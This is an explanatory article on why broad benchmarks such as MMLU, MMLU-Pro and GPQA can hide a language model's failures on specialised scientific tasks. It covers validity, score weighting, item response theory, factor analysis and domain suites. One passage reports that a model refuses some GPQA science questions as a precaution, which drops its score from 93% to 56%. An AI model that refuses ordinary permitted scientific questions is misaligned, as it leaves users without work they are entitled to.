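# Why general benchmarks miss the failures of language models in specialised fields, and how domain evaluation suites are built and validated

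## Broad benchmarks, narrow benchmarks and domain suites

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, so it can answer questions, write code or comment on a laboratory result. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking method, used to compare models with one another and with human test-takers. The best-known benchmarks are broad. They cover many school and university subjects and give a single percentage score. Chemists, physicians and materials scientists usually want to know whether a model can do a certain part of their work, and many of them have built their own tests.

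### Items, tasks and scores

A benchmark consists of items, each of which is a question or problem together with the means of scoring it. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a broad benchmark of the same name, includes an example from optics. A thin lens has a refractive index of 1.53 (a measure of how strongly its material bends light) and a focal length of 10 inches in air. What is its focal length under water, which has an index of 1.33? Ten options follow, labelled A to J, all between 10 and 50 inches.

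In air, the strength of the lens is proportional to 1.53 − 1, or 0.53. Under water, it is proportional to the ratio of the two indices minus 1, or 1.53 / 1.33 − 1, which is about 0.15. The lens is therefore about 3.5 times weaker, and its focal length is 3.5 times longer, at 35.2 inches. The answer key lists this value, option H, as correct. The other nine options are distractors, and a good distractor attracts solvers who make a specific mistake. A solver who subtracts one index from the other instead of dividing gets 26.5 inches and may choose option F, 25.2 inches.

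Marking requires no judgement because a program searches the model's output for the words "answer is" followed by a letter and compares the letter with the key. If two such searches find nothing, the program picks an option at random.

A task is a kind of work that many items test, such as calculating how lenses behave. An aggregate score combines the results over all items or tasks into one number. A question-weighted mean counts every question equally, so a subject with many questions has more influence on the total. A task-weighted mean counts every task equally, however many questions it has.

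### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the test now known as MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because they thought existing benchmarks had gaps. Models had overtaken people on GLUE, a set of language exercises from 2018, within a year of its release, and had matched them on its harder replacement about as quickly. Yet they still fell well short of people in overall language understanding. They had also been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but existing benchmarks tested very little of that material.

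Hendrycks and colleagues built an exam from 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which graduate and undergraduate students collected from free online sources. These included practice questions for the US medical licensing examination and the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. The exam covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. The researchers call these subjects "tasks", a looser use of the word, since a subject like college chemistry includes many kinds of work. They chose multiple choice because there was no standard way to mark free writing, and they hoped that the breakdown by subject would expose a model's blind spots.

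With four options per question, blind guessing earns 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, got 43.9%, and its smaller versions did no better than guessing. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. The paper estimated 89.8% for experts, using the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile where one was available and an educated guess elsewhere, so the expert figure is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

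GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. More than a year later, the leading models of several companies still scored between 86% and 87%, and GPT-4o, which had improved by more than ten points on a mathematics benchmark, gained only about one on MMLU. This is called saturation, which means scores are so near the top that a test no longer separates models. Wang and colleagues attributed it to the small number of answer options, which makes elimination and lucky guesses easy, and to the large share of questions that need recall more than reasoning. Some questions also had a wrong answer key or no correct answer, which lowers the score a perfect model could get.

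MMLU-Pro was built to fix this. It merged MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 disciplines and dropped 5,886 questions as too easy because more than four of eight small open models answered them correctly. It then added problems from a website of worked science and engineering exercises and from two existing collections, TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem, and SciBench, which draws on college science exams. GPT-4-Turbo, a strong model at the time, reduced worked solutions to short answers and wrote more distractors. Human experts checked the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro then searched for distractors that might be correct, and the experts reviewed those again.

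MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, including 6,810 from MMLU, and 83% of all its questions have the full ten options. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4-Turbo 63.7%, a gap of nine points, compared with one point on MMLU. Changing the wording of the prompt typically moved scores by about two points, compared with four or five on MMLU. GPT-4o also scored 19 points higher when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, against a gain of 1.5 points on MMLU, which is fair evidence that the new questions take several steps to solve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice, even with ten options, may capture less of a model's understanding than open answers would.

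For GPQA, David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write new graduate-level questions instead of collecting old exam questions. The name stands for "Google-Proof Q&A" because a clever outsider should not be able to answer the questions by searching the web. The team wanted them for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do, not as a revision of MMLU, but developers adopted GPQA as a harder test of scientific knowledge. It has 448 questions, and skilled, motivated people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, according to the overview *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024).

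Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, lists scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. The 34% is also the result for all 448 questions, so the human figures may well not be specific to these 198 and are safer to treat as a rough guide than as a pass mark for models.

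### Where scores stand in late 2026

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, call MMLU-Pro and GPQA the "de facto currency" for judging language models and observe that people often treat two models with similar scores as interchangeable. The leading models now score nearly the same on GPQA Diamond. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 96.4%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198, in a run that the research institute Epoch AI started on 13 October 2026, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI reported 96.0% in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The announcement compares six models from three companies, whose GPQA Diamond scores range from 92.6% to 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions.

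Developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond have been reliable, at least until recently. Epoch AI re-ran the test on the best available model from each of eight developers, covering releases from 2023 to 2025, and found no significant difference from the reported scores. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The way a test is run can change the score much more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a precaution against misuse, and the testing company Vals AI let another Anthropic model answer those questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% with the substitute and 55.56% for Claude Fable 5 alone, with refusals counted as wrong.

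The highest scores on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page are 89.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 89.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so the company has probably stopped running the test on new ones. Its main index consists of nine tests, which don't include MMLU-Pro or GPQA, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

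Laboratories still report GPQA Diamond scores but have largely stopped reporting MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's September tables include GPQA Diamond but not MMLU-Pro. Anthropic gave a GPQA Diamond score of 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, according to a reader's list in the Hacker News thread *System Card*. Vals AI, an outside tester, now says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that the benchmark has saturated and that the company has stopped running it on new releases. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that tests their builders expected to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

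### Narrow benchmarks and domain suites

A narrow benchmark tests one task, such as working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, a routine job in chemistry. The spectrum shows which radio frequencies the molecule's hydrogen atoms absorb in a strong magnetic field. Hydrogens in different positions give separate signals, and the area of each signal is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for instance, both consist of two carbons, six hydrogens and an oxygen, but ethanol gives three signals with areas in the ratio 3:2:1, while dimethyl ether gives one because its six hydrogens all sit in equivalent positions. A narrow benchmark for this task might hold several hundred spectra, most of them far harder to interpret, and score a model by the share of structures it gets right. That score is easy to understand,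 but it doesn't measure how well the model handles the rest of chemistry.

A domain suite covers one field, or a group of related fields, with several tasks, usually at several levels of difficulty. A chemistry suite might include tasks on interpreting spectra, predicting the product of a reaction, planning a synthesis and estimating how well a compound dissolves. Each task has its own score, and its items range from textbook exercises to problems that would challenge a specialist. The results can then show that a model handles reactions well and spectra badly, or that it can interpret the spectra of small molecules but not large ones. Separate narrow benchmarks could in principle give the same information, but their builders use different prompts, marking and sets of models, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the tests.

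Domain suites also differ from broad benchmarks in where their items come from. Of the 1,132 chemistry questions in MMLU-Pro, 741 come from the website of worked exercises, 213 from SciBench and 178 from MMLU. These are reasonable sources of hard questions, but no step in the construction started from a list of what chemists do, which is the natural starting point for a domain suite. HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medicine, starts closer to the work. According to Artificial Analysis, it consists of 5,000 health conversations, on matters from emergency referrals to global health, and physicians wrote the rubrics (lists of criteria with points) for marking the replies. OpenAI's September tables also include a version for professional use, HealthBench Professional, and two life sciences tests, LifeSciBench and GeneBench Pro.

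### What makes a score valid

A benchmark is valid if it measures the ability its builders want to measure, which is called the construct. The notion of validity comes from the study of human examinations. For the spectrum benchmark, the construct might be the ability to identify an unknown compound from its NMR spectrum.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability a test is meant to measure. A benchmark might test whether a model can work out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. If each item supplies the molecular formula and offers two candidate structures, such as ethanol and dimethyl ether, the model needs only to count the signals, and it would be right half the time by guessing. If the spectra come from published papers in the model's training data, it may recognise the numbers and recall the compound's name. In either case, a model could score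 well with little ability to deduce structures. Asking for the structure without options, and using spectra measured from new compounds, would make the same score much better evidence.

Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the important parts of the construct. A benchmark of only small, pure compounds with clean hydrogen spectra would have low content validity, even if its builders checked every item carefully. Working chemists also read carbon spectra, combine them with the molecule's mass, and identify signals from leftover solvent or impurities. Experienced chemists can judge content validity without running a model, by comparing the items with their own work.

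Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance outside the test. If the benchmark has it, a model that solves 80% of its spectra should also be right more often in a working laboratory than one that solves 60%. Chemists can later confirm a structure there by growing a crystal and examining it with X-rays. A benchmark can have predictive validity without content validity, or the reverse. A test on small clean molecules might still forecast laboratory results well if models that are good at easy spectra tend to be good at messy ones. A realistic set of items might forecast them poorly if chemists in practice give the model hints that the benchmark leaves out. A laboratory that chooses a model for its spectra by GPQA score also relies on predictive validity, although GPQA is less similar to the laboratory's work. Checking whether a score predicts laboratory performance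 requires results from the laboratory itself, which cost far more to gather than another run of the benchmark.

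## What a single overall score records and what it hides

An overall score is a weighted average of a model's scores on the separate tasks in a benchmark. As a formula,

S = Σ w_t p_t

where p_t is the share of questions on task t that the model answers correctly, w_t is the weight of that task, and the sum runs over all tasks. The weights add up to 1. A question-weighted mean sets each weight to the task's share of the questions, and a task-weighted mean makes all the weights equal.

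### What one failed task costs

A task with 4% of the questions has a weight of 0.04 in the overall score. A model that gets all of them wrong instead of all of them right loses 4 points overall, which is the most it can lose from this task. Usually the loss is smaller. Falling from 85% on the task to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, lowers the overall score by only 2.4 points.

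The formula also limits what a reader can infer about the task from the overall score. A model that scores 98% overall lost 2 points, so it must have got at least half of the task right. A model that scores 96% lost 4 points, and its score on the task could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Many kinds of work make up far less than 4% of a broad benchmark. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, so failing every question in a 100-question subject lowers the overall score by 0.7 points. Chemistry makes up 9.4% of MMLU-Pro. If one in twenty of its chemistry questions required reading a spectrum, a model that got all of those wrong would lose about half a point overall. Rewording the prompt typically changes an MMLU-Pro score more, by about two points.

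### Two models and three rankings

Suppose a chemistry benchmark has 1,000 questions in five tasks, and two models, X and Y, take it. All the figures here are invented.

| Task | Questions | Model X | Model Y | Points added to X's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling chemical facts | 400 | 90% | 86% | +1.6 |
| Predicting reaction products | 300 | 85% | 82% | +0.9 |
| Estimating properties | 200 | 80% | 78% | +0.4 |
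| Planning a synthesis | 60 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Interpreting spectra | 40 | 20% | 65% | −1.8 |
| Question-weighted mean | | 82.5% | 81.4% | +1.1 |
| Task-weighted mean | | 69.0% | 76.2% | |
| All five steps in a row | | 8.6% | 25.0% | |

X is slightly better at the three largest tasks and far worse at the smallest. Its 45-point deficit on spectra takes only 1.8 points off its overall lead because that task has 4% of the questions, while its 4-point advantage on chemical facts adds 1.6. X therefore has the higher question-weighted mean, although Y is more than seven points ahead when each task counts equally.

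The question-weighted ranking depends on how many spectra the builders collected. With 65 spectrum questions instead of 40, and the same success rates, Y would rank slightly ahead. Equal weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since a builder who splits one task into two gives that task more influence on the task-weighted mean. The ADeLe Team, which promotes an alternative way to evaluate AI, describes aggregate scores as averages over an arbitrary distribution of items. It thinks such scores worked well when each model did one job and the test resembled that job, but work less well for general-purpose models, which people use for an ever wider range of tasks.

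Researchers who reuse published benchmark results also have to choose weights. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboard rankings, pools results from LiveBench, a benchmark with several categories of tasks. The pooled score gives more weight to categories with more tasks and, as the paper cautions, differs from the official LiveBench leaderboard score. Two people can therefore correctly quote different LiveBench scores for the same model.

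The last row of the table describes a project in which a chemist needs all five skills in succession: recall the relevant chemistry, predict a product, estimate its properties, plan a route to it and confirm from a spectrum that the right compound formed. If success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next, the chance of completing the project is the product of the five scores. For X this is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.20, or 8.6%. For Y it is 25.0%, about three times as high.

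Steps in real projects are rarely independent, because a hard compound is likely to cause trouble at several of them. This can raise the chance of completing the whole chain, but never above the chance of passing the weakest step, which is 20% for X and 65% for Y. A chemist who notices a failed step and repeats it, or does it by hand, can exceed that limit. The product of the pass rates is therefore a poor forecast of what a team of people and models will achieve, but it shows why an average is a bad guide to work in which one failure spoils the rest.

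### The two-parameter model of item response theory

Averages treat every question within a task alike, although some questions are harder than others and some separate strong models from weak ones better. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates these properties of the questions together with the ability of the test-takers. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly as

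P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which the average test-taker usually sits at 0 and most of the rest lie between −2 and 2. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Discrimination sets how steeply the probability rises as ability passes that point.

If two questions both have difficulty 0 but discriminations of 2 and 0.2, a weak model with ability −1 has a 12% chance of answering the first correctly, and a strong model with ability 1 has an 88% chance. On the second question their chances are 45% and 55%, so an answer to it gives little evidence about which model is stronger. Nobody knows the discrimination, difficulty and ability values in advance. A program finds the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable, much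 as a teacher could work out from a class's results which pupils are strong and which questions were hard.

Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment, because even a very weak model gets some questions right by luck. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, describes the three-parameter version, which adds a minimum probability of answering correctly. With four options, this minimum is 25%, and the probability rises towards 100% for stronger models.

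Item response theory is another way to choose weights, this time from data. In its two-parameter version, once the properties of the questions are known, the estimate of a model's ability depends only on which questions it got right, with each right answer weighted by that question's discrimination. Questions on which generally strong models do no better than weak ones get low weight. Some of these are badly written, but others may test a specialised skill that isn't correlated with general strength, and the method alone doesn't separate the two kinds.

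The usual form of the theory also assumes that each model has a single ability, so if discrimination is positive, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. X and Y break this assumption because X is ahead on facts and far behind on spectra. To represent both results, the analyst has to give each model more than one ability and check whether the extra ability improves the fit.

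### An audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, ran this check on MMLU. They took the answers of 1,000 open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to all 14,042 test questions, about 14 million answers. The models came from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 869 of them were distinct. The estimates of question difficulty were very stable. When they split the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated difficulty separately in each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

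MMLU's designers had already sorted its subjects into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and the rest. The 19 STEM subjects have 3,153 questions and the other 38 have 10,889, so about 78% of the overall score comes from outside STEM. Paquin and Jain gave each model one ability for STEM and another for everything else, and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between the two. A simpler comparison, which used equal numbers of questions from each side and corrected for measurement error, gave 0.977.

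Paquin and Jain stress that the correlation is below 1, and the data favour two abilities over one. When they hid 5% of the answers, about 704,000, the version with two abilities predicted them better. But the gain averaged only about 0.0003 per hidden answer on the logarithmic scale they used, so for most models one number would have done almost as well.

Even when scores are highly correlated, the overall ranking can still lead to bad choices among the top models. Paquin and Jain compared the 50 best models by overall score with the 50 best by STEM score and found that 11 of the overall top 50 (22%) were missing from the STEM top 50. Two of the overall top ten were missing from the STEM top ten. For non-STEM scores, only 8% of the overall top 50 were missing. If a laboratory had used overall rank to shortlist models for scientific work, about one in five would not have made a shortlist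 based on STEM scores.

Paquin and Jain acknowledge that the 22% does not show that STEM is a separate ability. The STEM ranking is noisier because it rests on fewer questions. When they replaced the STEM questions with the same number drawn at random from the whole test, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out. When they drew 19 whole subjects at random instead, 22.4% did, practically the same as for STEM. A user who cares about any particular group of 19 subjects would apparently face much the same problem with the overall ranking. Sampling error also moves individual ranks a good deal. In seven pairs of duplicate models with nearly identical overall accuracy, STEM ranks within a pair differed by a median of three places and in one case by 23.

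Overall and STEM ability were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5% of the 1,000 models. The largest gaps were in models tuned for reasoning, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which was 0.88 standard deviations better in STEM than elsewhere. The overall score therefore described most models well but some specialised ones badly, and a scientist is probably more likely than most users to want a specialised one.

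*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates a general trait and a separate trait for each exam subject. Most subjects clustered near the general trait. Mathematics and physics, at both high-school and college level, departed from it most clearly.

In the audit, Paquin and Jain also sorted models into bands of similar overall ability and tested whether models from different developers had the same odds of answering each question correctly. Compared with Meta's Llama models of similar ability, the Mixtral models had moderately or strongly different odds on 42.9% of the questions, the Solar models on 44.9% and the Yi models on 30.2%. For all three families, the share was about seven percentage points higher on STEM questions than on other questions. Two models with the same overall ability can therefore have quite different chances of answering the same physics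 question correctly, depending on who trained them.

The audit's most ambitious claim, that MMLU mainly rewards recall of facts rather than reasoning, has weaker support. Paquin and Jain tried to predict a question's difficulty from nine measurable features of its text, such as the length of the longest chain of logical operations. Together, the features explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Paquin and Jain then tested whether the features affected difficulty differently in STEM and other subjects. Under their strictest test, only the density of names and other specific entities clearly did. They tested only open models and leave open whether the results extend to the leading closed ones.

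### The case for a general factor

The strong correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability fits a larger pattern in which models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks look unrelated. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence explained it.

Researchers usually study such patterns with factor analysis. They start from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between benchmarks. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor. When there is only one factor, a benchmark's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in those scores that the factor explains.

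*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models' results on ten benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis. A comparison with random data suggested keeping one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond had the highest loading on this factor, 0.943, so the factor accounts for 89% of the variation in its scores. MMLU-Pro had a loading of 0.825, which corresponds to 68%. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had the lowest loading, 0.768, which corresponds to 59%. The ten benchmarks also included tests of programming, instruction-following and work in a computer terminal.

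Epoch AI also found that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories. An earlier study of 591 open models by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns summarises, found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for human test batteries between 40% and 60%.

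Epoch AI has built a single scale on this pattern, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, assumes that a model's accuracy on a benchmark is 0% below a certain capability, then rises roughly in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%. The index sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

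These results are a good reason to take overall scores seriously. If two models score far apart on a broad test and nothing else is known about them, the higher-scoring one is the better bet for almost any task, including a specialised one. A strong general factor also makes some benchmarks redundant, since a developer who already has ten highly correlated scores learns little from an eleventh of the same kind.

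### What a general factor leaves open

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, but not how well any of them performs, because factor analysis normally begins by rescaling every benchmark to the same average and spread. Suppose five models score 80, 84, 88, 92 and 96% on a general test, and 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% on a test of spectrum interpretation. The scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation, yet the best model still gets nine spectra in ten wrong. A chemist could use the general factor to choose the model likely to be the least bad at spectra, but not to judge whether any model is good enough to use.

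The share of variance that a factor explains also depends on which models the researchers include. The 156 models vary widely in strength, and a strong recent model beats a weak old one on nearly everything. A scientist usually chooses among a few leading models with similar general abilities. If the standard deviation of general ability in this group is a fifth of that in the full set, its variance falls to one twenty-fifth, from 75 parts to 3. If the remaining 25 parts, which reflect differences specific to each benchmark, stay the same, the general factor explains 3 parts out of 28, or about 11%. These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning holds for any group of similar models. Epoch AI cautions that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results span many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

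Krakauer grouped models by release date to see whether the pattern changed over time, using scores on MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test. The leading component of the scores explained 92% of the variance for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released over the following six months, and 64% for four released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length appeared. (A component is similar to a factor, except that it also absorbs variation specific to one benchmark.) A decline is what one would expect if developers had begun to specialise. But four models are far too few to establish one, as Krakauer acknowledges, and some of the drop could come from saturation, since scores near the ceiling differ mostly by chance.

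The size of a model accounts for part of the general factor. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and tracking objects that people swap. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and a model's number of parameters predicted its score on this factor fairly well. Kearns then let model size influence abilities directly and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. The revised analysis had two large factors in place of the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A smaller factor, which covered similar tasks in both analyses, went from 16% to 14%.

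Kearns describes the dominant factor as a stand-in for size, but his results suggest that the S-shaped curve was mainly responsible for splitting it. An analysis that used the curve but left out size also gave two large factors, which explained 41% and 37% of the variance. When scores lie between a guessing floor and a ceiling, a straight-line analysis can apparently make abilities look more unified than they are. Even so, the tasks remained positively correlated after he removed the effect of size, with an average correlation of 0.48, down from 0.64. A general tendency therefore remains, though it is weaker than one would infer from the headline figure of 72%.

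The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave 44 tasks to 60 models and found eight factors, which they labelled as skills such as long-document comprehension, domain question answering and graduate-level reasoning. GPQA and TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, are both question-and-answer tests but fell under different factors. Maimon and colleagues used a different rule from Haznitrama and colleagues to decide how many factors to keep, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. With only 60 models for 44 tasks, the finer distinctions may not be reliable. Still, a wide range of tasks shows differences that ten well-known benchmarks do not.

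Maimon and colleagues also compared two models with almost identical ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The models had clearly different strengths across the eight factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly reports that one general dimension dominated a set of 39 benchmarks, but that removing it revealed a second, which the author named after Anthropic's Claude models.

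Haznitrama and colleagues, who found the 75% factor, also built a test whose results it failed to predict. Their version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test, shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the model must choose the missing figure from eight. Across ten models, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, got 49% right, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 40% and GPT-5 with 28%, while people average about 81%. On an easy picture version of another test, which involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, the order reversed, and GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1 against 0.03 for the Qwen model. All of these models date from 2025, and ten is a small sample.

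Narrow scientific tasks may also need an ability that most broad benchmarks barely test, as these picture puzzles do. Finding out requires measuring models' failures in each field, because correlations between general tests cannot settle the question. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that highly specialised models may receive low scores on its index "despite being very capable within their domain."

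### Equal scores and different errors

Correlations between benchmarks compare overall scores, whereas Yang and Wang measured how often two models with similar scores give different answers to the same question. They used existing answers to MMLU-Pro from the benchmark's creators and answers to GPQA from HELM, a public collection of evaluation results. Among the best models, those with more than 60% accuracy, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of GPQA questions.

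If two models each get 70% right and their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on 42% of the questions, and they will also disagree on a few more where both are wrong. The observed disagreement rates of 16% to 38% are lower than that, so the models tend to fail on the same questions, as we would expect from a general factor. But the rates are still much too high for the models to be interchangeable, since at 38% two models answer more than a third of the questions differently.

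Yang and Wang conclude that the models differ systematically, reasoning that every model got the same prompts and ran in a mode that always produces the same answer to the same input. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because such a model may still change its answer when the question is reworded, and Yang and Wang did not measure how often this happens. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore come from sensitivity to wording. Their measure also counts questions that both models get wrong in different ways, so it overstates the difference between the sets of questions the models get right.

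The models' MMLU-Pro answers date from 2024, and today's best models cannot have the same range of disagreement. If one model gets seven of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions wrong and another gets eight, as the best ones now do, they can disagree on at most 15 questions, which is less than 8%. Harder scientific tests, where scores are lower, leave room for large disagreement, but these data don't show how much there is.

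To show why the location of errors matters, Yang and Wang simulated a study of 10,000 patients that tests whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse events, such as rashes, than a standard one. Half the patients take each drug. An AI annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether an event occurred. In the simulated data, the new drug's true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0, which corresponds to an event in about 50% of patients on the new drug and 30% of those on the standard one.

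| Annotator | Accuracy | Kind of error | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | Flips 15% of all labels at random | 0.62 |
| 2 | 93.6% | Misses 25% of events with the new drug, 1% with the standard drug | 0.37 |
| 3 | 93.8% | Misses 3% of events with the new drug, 30% with the standard drug | 1.43 |

Annotator 1 makes the most mistakes, but equally often in both groups. Its random errors pull event rates towards 50%, so the rate for the standard drug rises from about 30% to 36%, the rate for the new drug stays at 50%, and the difference between the drugs shrinks. Annotator 2 records events in only about 38% of patients on the new drug and barely changes the rate for the standard drug, which makes the new drug look much safer than it is. Annotator 3 does the opposite and makes the new drug look more dangerous.

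Both of the more accurate annotators give a worse estimate than the least accurate one, which has an error of 0.38. Annotator 3's error is slightly higher, at 0.43, and annotator 2's is much higher, at 0.63. The arithmetic is the same as for X and Y. Events among patients on the new drug make up about a quarter of all records, and annotator 2 gets 75% of them right. It is almost perfect on the other three quarters, so its overall accuracy stays above 93% even though it fails on the records that matter most to the study.

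Yang and Wang invented the error patterns, so the simulation shows only that such a bias can occur. To see whether it does in practice, they repeated two published studies, using eight language models in place of the people who had coded the texts. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States. With essay scores from human graders, the estimated improvement in pupils' argumentative writing on social studies was 0.44 on the study's scale. With scores from the models, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The estimate closest to the human graders' came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with theirs, although the best-agreeing model had a correlation of 0.73.

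The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original coders' labels clearly showed that it does. Some of the models reproduced this result, but two of the eight, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, produced the opposite one. Pairs of annotators disagreed on between 29% and 66% of the news fragments. Deciding whether a news item credits an official requires judgement, so the human labels are not a perfect standard either. The models were also only small and mid-sized. But even if the human coders were wrong, the spread between models would be a problem for a researcher, because her conclusion would still depend on which model she chose.

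*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a more recent study, found the same kind of divergence among seven language models that rated the same texts. The researchers measured agreement by how much of the variation in ratings could be explained by a component common to all seven models. This component explained 85% of the variation for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, but only 60% on average across all the qualities studied. For most of these qualities, replacing the seven ratings with a single consensus rating would therefore lose a good deal of information.

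## Task-level failures behind high general scores

Most of the examples so far, in which a good average hides one weak task, are hypothetical or come from the social sciences. Since late 2025, several research groups have tested language models on many kinds of scientific work and published the results for each task. Scores differ widely between tasks, but it is harder to establish why. A model may lack knowledge of the subject or the right software, it may be unable to handle the files it receives, or the questions on one task may be harder than those on another.

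### Planning a synthesis and reading a spectrum

Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) is a domain suite for biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, started with research projects that interested specialists, such as finding new ways to make the malaria drug artemisinin. They divided each project into tasks that recur across projects, which they call scenarios. The artemisinin project, for example, involves predicting reaction products and working out a compound's structure from its NMR spectrum.

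A panel of experts in each field chose about ten scenarios. The suite has 43 scenarios and 1,125 questions, with 486 on materials, 276 on chemistry, 200 on biology and 163 on physics. Where a suitable open dataset existed, the team used scripts to turn its entries into questions. Experts wrote the rest, which were mainly about experiments, and a panel reviewed every question. The answers are short or multiple-choice, so a program can mark them.

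GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. On SDE, it had the best scores in materials science (0.75) and physics (0.60), while Claude Opus 4.1 led in biology (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in chemistry (0.60). Song and colleagues see a consistent gap between scores on general science questions and scores on questions tied to research. Such a gap is plausible, but averages on two different tests are weak evidence for it, because a test's average depends on how hard its questions are.

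The differences within SDE are more informative. GPT-5 scored 0.85 (about 41 of 48 questions) on retrosynthesis, which means planning a synthesis backwards from the target compound, and 0.23 (about 7 of 31) on identifying structures from NMR spectra. A chemist who used GPT-5 for both tasks would usually get a sensible route and then a wrong identification of the product. The NMR questions make up only 2.8% of SDE, so if GPT-5 had done as well on them as on retrosynthesis, its question-weighted score over the whole suite would have risen by only 1.7 points. Every model in the study had a similarly wide range of scores.

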